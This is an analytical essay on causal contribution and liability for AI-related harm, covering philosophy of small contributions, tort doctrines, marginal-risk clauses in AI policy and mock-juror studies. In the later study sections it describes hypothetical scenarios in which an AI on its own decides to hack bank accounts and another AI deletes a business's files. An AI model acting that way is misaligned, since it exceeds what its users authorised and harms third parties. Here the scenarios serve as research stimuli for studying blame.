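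When a rerun continues past the chatbot's first changed reply, the user's recorded messages no longer show what the user would have written next. Another language model could simulate the user, but the court would then be relying on a prediction of how a real person would have responded. Testimony from doctors and the user's reactions to earlier safe replies would usually be better evidence.

Each alleged fault therefore calls for a different test:

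| Alleged fault | What the logs or a rerun can show | What other evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot encouraged the user | How often a safeguard would have changed the reply | Whether a different reply would have changed the user's decision |
| The chatbot kept talking | When a rule for ending conversations would have applied | Whether the user would have sought help or gone to another chatbot |
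| The company alerted nobody | When its monitoring had enough information to raise an alarm | Whether parents or police would have acted in time |
| The company gave parents no warning | When the child used the app, and for how long | Whether the parents would have read the warning and stopped the child |

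## Judging contributions that are tiny or replaceable

People who contributed to a harm often excuse themselves by saying "my part made no difference" or "if I had not done it, someone else would have". The first excuse usually concerns diffuse contribution, as in the thousand-document case, and the second concerns preemption, where a backup was ready to take over. Either excuse can be true of everyone involved, so accepting it would clear all the people who together produced the harm.

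### Five mistakes about small contributions

The philosopher Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, lists five errors that people make when they judge one person's part in a joint result:

1. **Taking a share of the total.** If five people save 25 lives together, it is tempting to credit each with five. But if four people would have been enough, the fifth added nothing and could have saved someone else.
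2. **Ignoring sets of acts.** Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither made a difference, but together they killed him.
3. **Ignoring small chances.** A one-in-a-million chance matters if a million lives depend on it.
4. **Ignoring small effects.** A tiny harm to each of a million people can add up to a large one.
5. **Ignoring imperceptible effects.** People may be worse off even if they can't feel the difference.

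The fourth mistake is easy to make with AI because so many people use the same model. Suppose one web page raises the chance that a chatbot gives a wrong dose by 0.0005 percentage points. Over ten million questions about that dose, the page adds about 50 wrong answers.

Jonathan Glover illustrated the fifth mistake in 1975 with a story about bandits, which Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises. A hundred villagers each have a plate of 100 beans, and 100 bandits each take one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the plates end up empty. Glover concludes that each bandit did as much harm as if he had stolen one villager's whole lunch. Each bandit's share of the total harm matches what he added, because if he had stayed at home, the villagers would have kept 100 beans between them. Glover's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the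 share-of-the-total view that Parfit rejects, although it resembles that view.

Parfit later changed his mind about the second mistake. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he says that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. Each person should choose the act with the best expected results, given the evidence at the time. By that standard, a gunman who can't be sure that the other will fire and hit should not shoot, because his shot raises the chance of a death. This doesn't help with a gunman who is certain that the other will fire and hit.

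### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses expected value to answer the no-difference argument. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold should expect to cause

1/25 × 25 = 1

extra chicken to be raised and killed. Larger crates make no difference to the result, because the chance of triggering an order falls as the size of the order rises.

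The same reasoning works for the thousand-document case, where a chatbot repeats an error if at least 600 documents contain it. Suppose the error would harm 5,000 users, and an author about to publish it thinks the number of other documents containing it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. The author's document matters only if exactly 599 others contain the error. The chance of that is 1 in 1,000, so the expected number of users harmed by publishing it would be five.

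Kagan treats imperceptible effects separately. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. One switch adds so little current that the victim can't feel it, but all 1,000 together cause terrible pain. If no switch ever made a difference to how the victim felt, 1,000 switches would feel the same as none. Kagan and others conclude that some switch must make a difference, so expected value applies here too.

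### When the chance is far below average

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) points out that we often know roughly how far away the threshold is. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. One more sale could therefore lead him to print 5,000 extra T-shirts, but only if exactly 18,000 other people bought one.

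The chance of this would have to be 1 in 5,000 for the expected effect to be one T-shirt, but it is far smaller. If monthly sales follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500 (figures added here), the chance is about 1 in 80 billion. A buffer's reliability matters more than its size. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have similar buffers, such as meat that shops reliably fail to sell.

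The objection is right, but it can also count against the person making the excuse. If Richard's sales averaged 18,000 with the same spread, the chance that a given sale is decisive would be about 1 in 1,250, and each sale would cause about four extra T-shirts on average. Someone who writes a false document has almost no expected effect if at least 900 others are certain to contain the error. But if the number of others is equally likely to be anything from 590 to 609, the chance of being decisive is 1 in 20 and the expected number of users harmed is 250. Anyone who says their part made no difference should say how close they thought the threshold was.

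### Helping without making a difference

Another response is to deny that an act must make a difference to be useful. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, gives the example of people who vote to help a candidate win. Few of them expect their own vote to decide the election, but they still think of voting as progress towards a win, and Nefsky thinks they are right.

In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky says that an act can help if the outcome is still open and could depend partly on whether enough people act that way. Suppose 10,000 people each have a pint of water to share among 10,000 thirsty men in a desert. One pint gives each man about one drop, which seems too little to relieve anyone's thirst. But each pint can help while it is still open whether enough people will give. A pint could not help if the men were certain to get all the water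 they needed from elsewhere.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that a rule against joining any group that does harm can condemn harmless acts if it covers groups that might have existed but never will. For example, people would be crushed if everyone in a city walked down the same quiet street at once, but that is no reason for one person to avoid the street.

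Nefsky's account explains why a developer should care about adding to a danger whose outcome is not yet settled. But the reason to act weakens as the outcome becomes more certain, so in a case like Richard's it may be nearly as weak as the expected-value reason. Nefsky also thinks the duty is to help often enough over time, rather than on every occasion. That suits someone deciding how often to fly better than a company deciding whether to release one model.

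### If someone else would have done it

Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who can take a job researching chemical weapons. He opposes the work, but if he refuses, another chemist will take the job. Venkatesh (2023) explains in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* that Kagan's reply can't help here. George's research may have a large effect, but if the other chemist would certainly do the same work, the expected difference George makes is zero.

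Replacement is often only partial. Venkatesh suggests that someone who cuts their carbon emissions by a tonne probably cuts the world's total by less, because other people may burn some of the fuel instead. The same is true of an AI company that refuses to sell a tool for writing scam messages. If 1,000 scammers want the tool and 700 would buy an equivalent one from a rival, the refusal stops the other 300, so the excuse that someone else would have sold it holds for only 70% of the sales.

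Even when the excuse is entirely true, it helps only in deciding what to do next, not in settling who is answerable for what was done. George can use it when deciding whether to take the job, because refusing would not prevent the research. But if he takes the job and his research later kills people, he is answerable for it, and the chemist who would have been hired instead is not. Likewise, the chatbot's answer in the backup-page case was a cause of the user being misled, although the page they never read would have misled them anyway.

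Being answerable for an act means owing an explanation for it, and some explanations are good. For example, George might have taken the job to slow the research, knowing that his rival would have pursued it with enthusiasm. Glover held that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong, but he warned that people overlook side effects. One such effect is a spiral, in which a party's loss of votes causes it to lose more.

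According to *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), if everyone else is determined to do harm whatever I do, there is no point in refusing alone, and the fault lies with them. This is convincing when my choice really can't change what the others do. But suppose both chemists dislike the work and each would take the job only because the other would. Each then uses the other as an excuse, though they could stop the research by agreeing to refuse.

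Companies are often in the chemists' position. Venkatesh discusses the philosopher Iris Marion Young's analysis of the clothing industry, in which a manufacturer that treated its workers better would lose orders to a harsher rival. No manufacturer can fix this alone, so Venkatesh suggests the solution may have to be political and collective.

### What courts use instead

Courts have sometimes relaxed the but-for test when it would leave an injured person with no one to sue. The main examples involve several wrongdoers whose individual effects nobody can separate.

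In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so there was a 50% chance that each hunter was responsible. The Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to the hunters and held each liable for the whole injury unless he could show that he had not caused it.

Holding each company liable for the whole harm unless it can prove its innocence could work for a user who got dangerous instructions from one of two carelessly built chatbots and no longer has the conversation. The companies may have logs that would show which chatbot gave the instructions. This rule would not help when a thousand documents jointly caused an error, because there is no single unknown cause to identify. It also becomes harsher as the number of companies grows.

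*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with a larger group. About 200 companies had made DES, a drug that pregnant women took to prevent miscarriage and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. Decades later, few daughters could identify the maker of the pills their mothers had taken. The same court allowed them to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills that the daughter's mother took.

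Dividing damages by market share works well over many cases. A company that made 30% of the pills probably caused about 30% of the injuries, so if it pays 30% of each claim, it pays for roughly the harm it did. But this assumes that all the pills were equally dangerous, and AI models are not equally dangerous. Suppose company A has 60% of the market and its chatbot gives one dangerous answer per 100,000 conversations, while company B has 40% and its chatbot gives ten. A would pay 60% of the damages, although its chatbot gives only about 13% of the dangerous answers (0.6 out of 4.6). A court would need failure rates as well as usage figures.

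In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after several employers carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not determine whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that an employer was liable if its carelessness had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months.

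A similar rule might help the family of someone whose delusions several chatbots had encouraged over many months. But English courts have kept the exception narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), the House of Lords refused to infer that a hospital's mistake had blinded a premature baby merely because the mistake was one of several possible causes. A company could argue that a suicide that followed a divorce, an illness and conversations with a chatbot is more like *Wilsher* than *Fairchild*. The increase in risk must also be material. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an increase of 18% was enough, but one document in a thousand would rarely increase the risk by nearly that much.

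Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, goes further, proposing that wrongdoers pay only in proportion to their contribution, even when the causes are known. In one example, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause a crash. If the chance of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rainstorm, the paper's corrected figures attribute 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the contribution to the drunkenness and 18% to the rainstorm. The victim would recover 82% of the loss from the driver, whereas most courts would award all of it or nothing.

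Proportionate liability could fit a harm with several known causes, such as a defective model and an app that removed its safeguards, if tests could estimate the chances. Its weakness is that the victim bears any share that nobody pays. If ten developers each owe 10% of the damages and four are bankrupt, the victim loses 40%. Barker and Steele (2015), in *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability*, found no good general ethical argument for proportionate liability. They also reject the comparison with reducing a careless victim's damages. When only the defendants are at fault, it seems fairer for them than for the victim to bear the risk that one of them is bankrupt.

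| Rule | Many developers | Many data sources | Many agents | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed proof | Works if one of a few careless developers caused the harm | Poor fit if all the sources contributed | Works if one agent acted and the owners hold the logs | Proof that each was careless and that one of them did it |
| Market share | Works for similar products and many similar injuries | Could divide payment among identical copies, if publishing them was wrongful | Poor fit, because agents do different jobs | Usage figures and failure rates |
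| Increase in risk | Works for repeated exposure of the same kind | Fails if each source adds a trivial risk | Possible if several agents repeat the same unsafe step | Proof that each added a material risk |
| Partial liability | Works if tests can separate the causes | Possible for large groups of data | Possible if the owners can rerun the task | Probability of the harm given each cause |

None of these rules makes an innocent contribution wrongful. Someone who copied a wrong dose from a trusted handbook would usually owe nothing under any of them. If a single company runs all the agents, a court may not need to divide liability, since it can judge the system as a whole.

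### Marginal risk in AI policy

AI policy often uses the but-for test before any harm has happened. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and information. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made marginal risk the basis for judging open models, whose weights anyone can download. Its method is to identify a threat, assess the existing risk and defences, and then assess how much risk the open model adds and how easily society could defend against that added risk. The paper found that the research available at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk, partly because many studies of misuse did not compare open models with the tools and information people already had.

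California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It excludes the risk from information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Because of the last five words, a developer can point to a textbook or a website but not to a rival's chatbot, so two developers can't use each other's models as an excuse. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was weaker on this point. It excluded information available from sources other than the very large models it covered, so a developer could have used a smaller model as an excuse.

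Even SB 53 leaves a gap. When people post a chatbot's dangerous answers on ordinary websites, the information becomes available from a source other than a model, and the next developer can rely on that availability.

Companies have compared their models with rivals' more directly in their own policies. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. In its 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Two equally capable models that could each enable the same scenario would not meet that criterion.

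OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this, announce the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

That last condition prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, since only one of them can be the more protective. But the least careful developer still determines how far the others can relax their safeguards. Suppose three companies' safeguards block 99%, 95% and 60% of dangerous requests. If the first two adopted this clause, and relaxing made no meaningful difference to overall risk, both could drop to 61%. If the third company then improved its safeguards or withdrew its model, the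 other two would have the weakest safeguards. The clause should therefore require companies to restore their safeguards when the reason for relaxing them no longer applies.

### Three developers who each pass

Suppose the chance of a serious cyberattack in a given year is 1%, but rises to 5% if at least one model of a certain kind is available without safeguards. Developers A, B and C each plan to release such a model.

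| Comparison | Chance without the release | Chance with it | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if B and C release | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| B, if A and C release | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| C, if A and B release | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| All three together | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

Every developer passes the test because each counts the others' planned releases as part of the baseline, yet together they make an attack five times as likely. If developers could count only models that were already available, the first to release would fail.

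That rule would not stop a gradual increase. Suppose the limit is one percentage point per release. A's model raises the risk from 1% to 1.9%, B's slightly better one raises it to 2.8%, and C's raises it to 3.7%. Each passes because it adds only 0.9 points to the latest baseline, but together they add 2.7. B and C would fail if the baseline stayed at the original 1%. A limit on the combined risk would have the same effect, but someone would have to divide it among the developers.

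A marginal test can also miss Glover's spirals. If C drops a safeguard because A and B have none, C's model may add nothing to the immediate risk but make it easier for a fourth company to treat having no safeguard as normal.

### The best defence of the test

The marginal test is still often the right one for deciding what to do next. If A has already published its model's weights and people have copied them widely, nobody can recall them. Blocking equivalent models from B and C would then leave the chance of an attack at 5% and deny users any benefits those models offer. The test also requires critics to show that a model adds something beyond a web search, which is reasonable to ask before restricting it.

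This defence depends on the backup being real, equivalent and permanent. A rival's model that runs only on the rival's servers is a weaker excuse than one with published weights, because the rival can add safeguards or shut it down. Even a second open model may add some risk if it is cheaper to run or easier to use than the first, so equivalence needs testing too.

The right comparison also depends on who is deciding. B can't control what A and C do, so if their releases are fixed, B is right to ask what its own release would add. A government that can regulate all three has no reason to treat any of their releases as fixed. It should compare a world with all three models to one with none, and in this example it would find the four percentage points that each developer left out of its own assessment.

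## How people assign blame when an AI is involved

Jurors often use their ordinary sense of causation to decide what caused a harm. Formal definitions of causation depend on the same sense. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) note in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* that researchers have put much work into making structural causal models agree with human intuition. If people judge an AI's act differently from the same act by a person, that could change verdicts, and it is unclear which judgement a formal definition should match.

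### Imagining what would have happened

According to Gerstenberg and colleagues' counterfactual simulation model, people judge causation partly by running a but-for test in their heads. In their experiments, participants watched clips of ball A hitting ball B, which then rolled through a gate. One group judged whether A caused B to go through the gate, and another judged whether B would have missed without A. Across 18 clips, the two groups' answers were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.96), as Gerstenberg (2024) reports in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*.

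In two other clips, A knocked B away from the gate in exactly the same way, but in one of them a block would have stopped B anyway. People judged that A had prevented B from going in only in the other clip. Eye-tracking also suggests that people imagine what would have happened without A. When people were judging causation, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements before the collision ended near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% for people who judged only where B ended up.

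But people also care how a cause worked. When one ball hit a second, which knocked a third through the gate, the second ball got fairly high ratings, although the first would have done the job without it. The model therefore adds three more tests:

- Would a slight change to the cause have changed the details of the outcome?
- Would the cause have been enough without the others?
- Would the outcome still have depended on the cause if the others had been slightly different?

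In a case of preemption, ball A knocks the target in just before ball B would have. A passes the first two of these tests and B passes none. People give A close to the maximum rating, which is higher than the model can explain, and Gerstenberg counts such cases as unsolved. People are right to depart from the but-for test here, because neither ball passes it.

People's judgments also depart from the counterfactual test in a way that is harder to defend. Participants gave a low rating to a ball that knocked an obstacle out of the way, although the outcome depended on it. Jurors might also underrate the role of someone who switches off a chatbot's safety filter, because that, too, only removes an obstacle. But the evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Chang that Gerstenberg and colleagues describe, participants gave opening a gate for a moving toy train as much weight as pushing the train.

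Blame also depends on whether someone broke a rule. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews evidence that when people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they tend to change whatever was abnormal, including socially abnormal behaviour. Models of causation can include a similar ranking of what is normal. People also seem to consider how close someone came to being decisive, since they hold each person less responsible when several people each did enough to produce the outcome. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is also lower in such cases.

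### The same act by a person and by an AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which an AI or a person hacks hundreds of bank accounts. British and American participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for cause, blame and foreseeability. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party, so a lower rating means participants thought the losses depended more on that party.

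In the first study, a user asks an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides by itself to hack a bank. The 50 participants gave the AI 80 for cause and the user 42, an effect size of 0.78 (about 0.8 is usually considered large). The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided:

| What the AI decided | Cause (user, AI) | Blame (user, AI) | Foreseeability (user, AI) | Likelihood of losses without (user, AI) |
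|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user ordered the hack | 82, 62 | 87, 47 | 81, 52 | 24, 22 |
| To hack: the user wanted money | 51, 80 | 50, 74 | 42, 69 | 41, 19 |
| To seek money and to hack | 48, 78 | 49, 73 | 41, 69 | 48, 29 |

The differences between the user's and the AI's cause ratings had effect sizes of 0.52, 0.69 and 0.58. In the first row, participants considered the user more of a cause than the AI, even though they thought the losses depended about equally on both. Letting the AI choose the method raised its cause rating from 62 to 80, although the losses depended on it no more than before.

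For the third study, Carro and Lagnado recruited another 160 people and swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking. Combining the two studies shows how people judge the same act by each:

| Act | Cause (person, AI) | Blame (person, AI) | Likelihood of losses without (person, AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the hack | 82, 56 | 87, 57 | 24, 31 |
| Carrying out the order | 84, 62 | 87, 47 | 29, 22 |
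| Asking only for quick money | 51, 27 | 50, 26 | 41, 46 |
| Choosing to hack when asked for money | 93, 80 | 94, 74 | 23, 19 |

The person scored higher for both cause and blame in every row. The effect sizes were 0.73 to 0.88 for cause and 0.73 to 1.51 for blame. None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant.

This looks like an error if people are judging what caused the losses, because the person and the AI have the same place in the chain of events. It makes more sense if they are judging responsibility. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an order and an AI as more like a tool. That view fits an AI that always obeys better than one whose developer has trained it to refuse such orders.

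Different people took part in the two studies, and those in the second were about seven years older on average, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. But the gaps are large and all in the same direction.

### Adding a developer

The fourth study, again with about 160 people, added the company that built the AI. In one story, the company's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the company released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the company had not tested the AI properly.

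| Story | Rating | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, developer ignored its tests | Cause | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| | Likelihood of losses without | 59 | 24 | 29 |
| User wants money, developer tested too little | Cause | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| | Likelihood of losses without | 57 | 19 | 28 |

In the first story, participants rated the user highest as a cause, although they thought the losses would more likely than not have happened without the user. The user scored higher than the AI for cause and lower for dependence, with an effect size of 1.11 in both cases. Perhaps participants assumed that someone else would have misused such a dangerous AI. If so, this is a case of preemption, and they were right to call the user a cause anyway. The study did not test this explanation.

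Participants blamed the developer about equally for ignoring its tests (78) and for testing too little (82), although they thought the harm was more foreseeable in the first story. They may have judged the developer that tested too little by what it should have known, a standard also found in some formal measures of blame.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user who only wanted money. Their evidence is that the user's cause rating fell from 51 in the second study to 38. But the second study's story also said that the user wanted the money for a political campaign. The first study's story left that out, and the rating there was only 42, so the developer's presence may explain little of the drop.

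A fifth study gives stronger evidence that adding parties dilutes responsibility. It described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's cause rating fell to 25, while the model got 69 and the tool 78. The drop in the user's rating is an error, because describing the same AI in more detail doesn't change what the user did. The Shapley value has a similar weakness, since one party's share can fall when another party is counted as two.

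### Dividing fault among victim, user and deployer

Those ratings did not have to add up to anything, but jurors may have to divide fault into shares that total 100%. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans with university degrees to do this as mock jurors. They first taught them a simplified legal definition of fault that includes the but-for test. Each person then judged two of four stories about a $100,000 loss:

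- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan makes identical recordings of an influencer's voice crying for help, one with an AI and the rest with ordinary software. A scammer uses one of them to trick her husband, and nobody knows which.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition ignores an AI's advice to see a doctor and injures himself by fasting, which a friend had added to the AI's plan.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduces long extracts for other users.
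- **Data loss.** An AI deletes another business's files while fixing a slow website.

In the kidnapping story, the AI's recording fails the but-for test because the scammer could have used any of the other recordings. Most people followed the test. In one group, 44 of 52 answers assigned no fault to the deployer, the company that built and ran the AI. However, 16% of all answers to this story assigned some fault to the AI. The figure was nearly 40% for the leaked manuscript and 37% for the data loss, where the deployer did contribute to the harm.

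People often assigned the victims a large share of the fault. Once they could no longer blame the AI, they gave the dieter 64% of the fault on average and the owner of the deleted files 41%. The file owner had ignored two emails recommending backups.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether each party had caused the harm, and whether it should and could have prevented it. The answers predicted which party would get more fault much better than they predicted the size of each share. A party that ranked higher on these answers received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, but parties with identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. Formal rules usually require equal shares for equal roles. But yes-or-no answers can hide real differences between parties, so these unequal shares are not necessarily mistakes.

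### Where the AI's share goes

An AI can't be a defendant, so after the first round the researchers told everyone to divide the fault among the victim, the deployer and the user only. Three people had started with the same shares for the leaked manuscript: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. They reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways. The last column shows what the victim could recover if the court deducts the victim's share and both defendants can pay:

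| Mock juror's choice | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give all 15 points to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Raise everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Raise the victim's and user's shares, cut the deployer's | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

Overall, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story, which gave 97 answers to follow up. In 71 of these (73%), the victim, the user or both received a noticeably larger share of the fault. Most of these increases were no more than proportional, and American courts usually divide the share of someone who can't pay proportionally. The victim or user took on more than a proportional increase in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

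Which figure matters depends on what the AI's fault represents. If the AI is the deployer's product, or like its employee, there is a good argument for giving the deployer the AI's whole share, and even a proportional increase unfairly costs the victim money. The 27% is harder to defend on either view. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still included, so some of it may just be people changing their minds.

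### When a rule bars recovery

In some US states, a victim who bears at least half the fault recovers nothing. On a $100,000 loss, a victim with 49% of the fault can recover $51,000, but one with 50% gets $0. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people adjust their findings of fault to avoid this cutoff. They explained the rule to some participants and asked them to divide the fault again, with a calculator showing the payments. They told others only that the court would deduct the victim's share.

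The rule raised the chance that the victim's share was below 50% by an estimated 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to 12.5). Under a stricter rule, where any fault bars recovery, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.3 to 6.6). The researchers also tested two rules that can make one defendant pay for another's share. Across all four rules, the average shift towards the victim was 3.9 points (0.3 to 7.6).

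So the effect is probably small, but the test of the 50% rule was weak. Only 27 of the 69 answers under that rule had started with the victim's share between 50% and 70%, where a modest cut could take it below 50%. Three of those 27 fell below 50%. One person cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before.

Such a change is a factual error, because the juror's learning the rule does not alter how careless the victim was. It may still reflect a reasonable objection that one percentage point should not cost someone $51,000.

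Real juries may adjust more. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the blame in states where doing so would bar the victim from recovering damages than in states with no such bar. But that comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule because, for example, victims who expect to be barred may never go to trial.

### What invented cases leave out

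Participants in both studies were told what had happened, whereas the parties in a real trial usually dispute the facts. They also answered alone and online, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. Carro and Lagnado used variations of a single story, so their results may not apply to a suicide or a medical error. Nguyen and colleagues reminded people of their earlier answers, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds. The directions of these effects are therefore more informative than their exact sizes.

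### Checking a causal case before presenting it

Anyone making a causal case can first test it by swapping the AI and the human. For example, if the argument that a chatbot caused a harm seems weaker or stronger when a human adviser gives the same answers, something other than the but-for evidence is affecting the judgement. That difference may be relevant to blame, but the presenter should argue it as a point about blame rather than causation.

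It also helps to ask separately whether the harm would have happened anyway, who is to blame and how to divide the fault. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave quite different answers to the first two questions. The first question should specify the alternative being considered, such as no chatbot or the same chatbot with a safeguard.

The list of parties needs the same care. An expert who describes a system as a model, a planner and six tools could make the user or the deployer seem less important. Presenting the system once as a whole and once in parts would show whether the verdict depends on the description. If someone gives the AI a share of the fault, the presenter should ask why, then calculate the payments twice, once with that share assigned to the deployer and once with it divided proportionally among the other parties.

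The presenter should check how close each share is to any legal threshold. Estimates of 45% and 55% for a victim's fault may both be reasonable, but under a 50% bar, a victim with a $100,000 loss would recover $55,000 at 45% fault and nothing at 55%.
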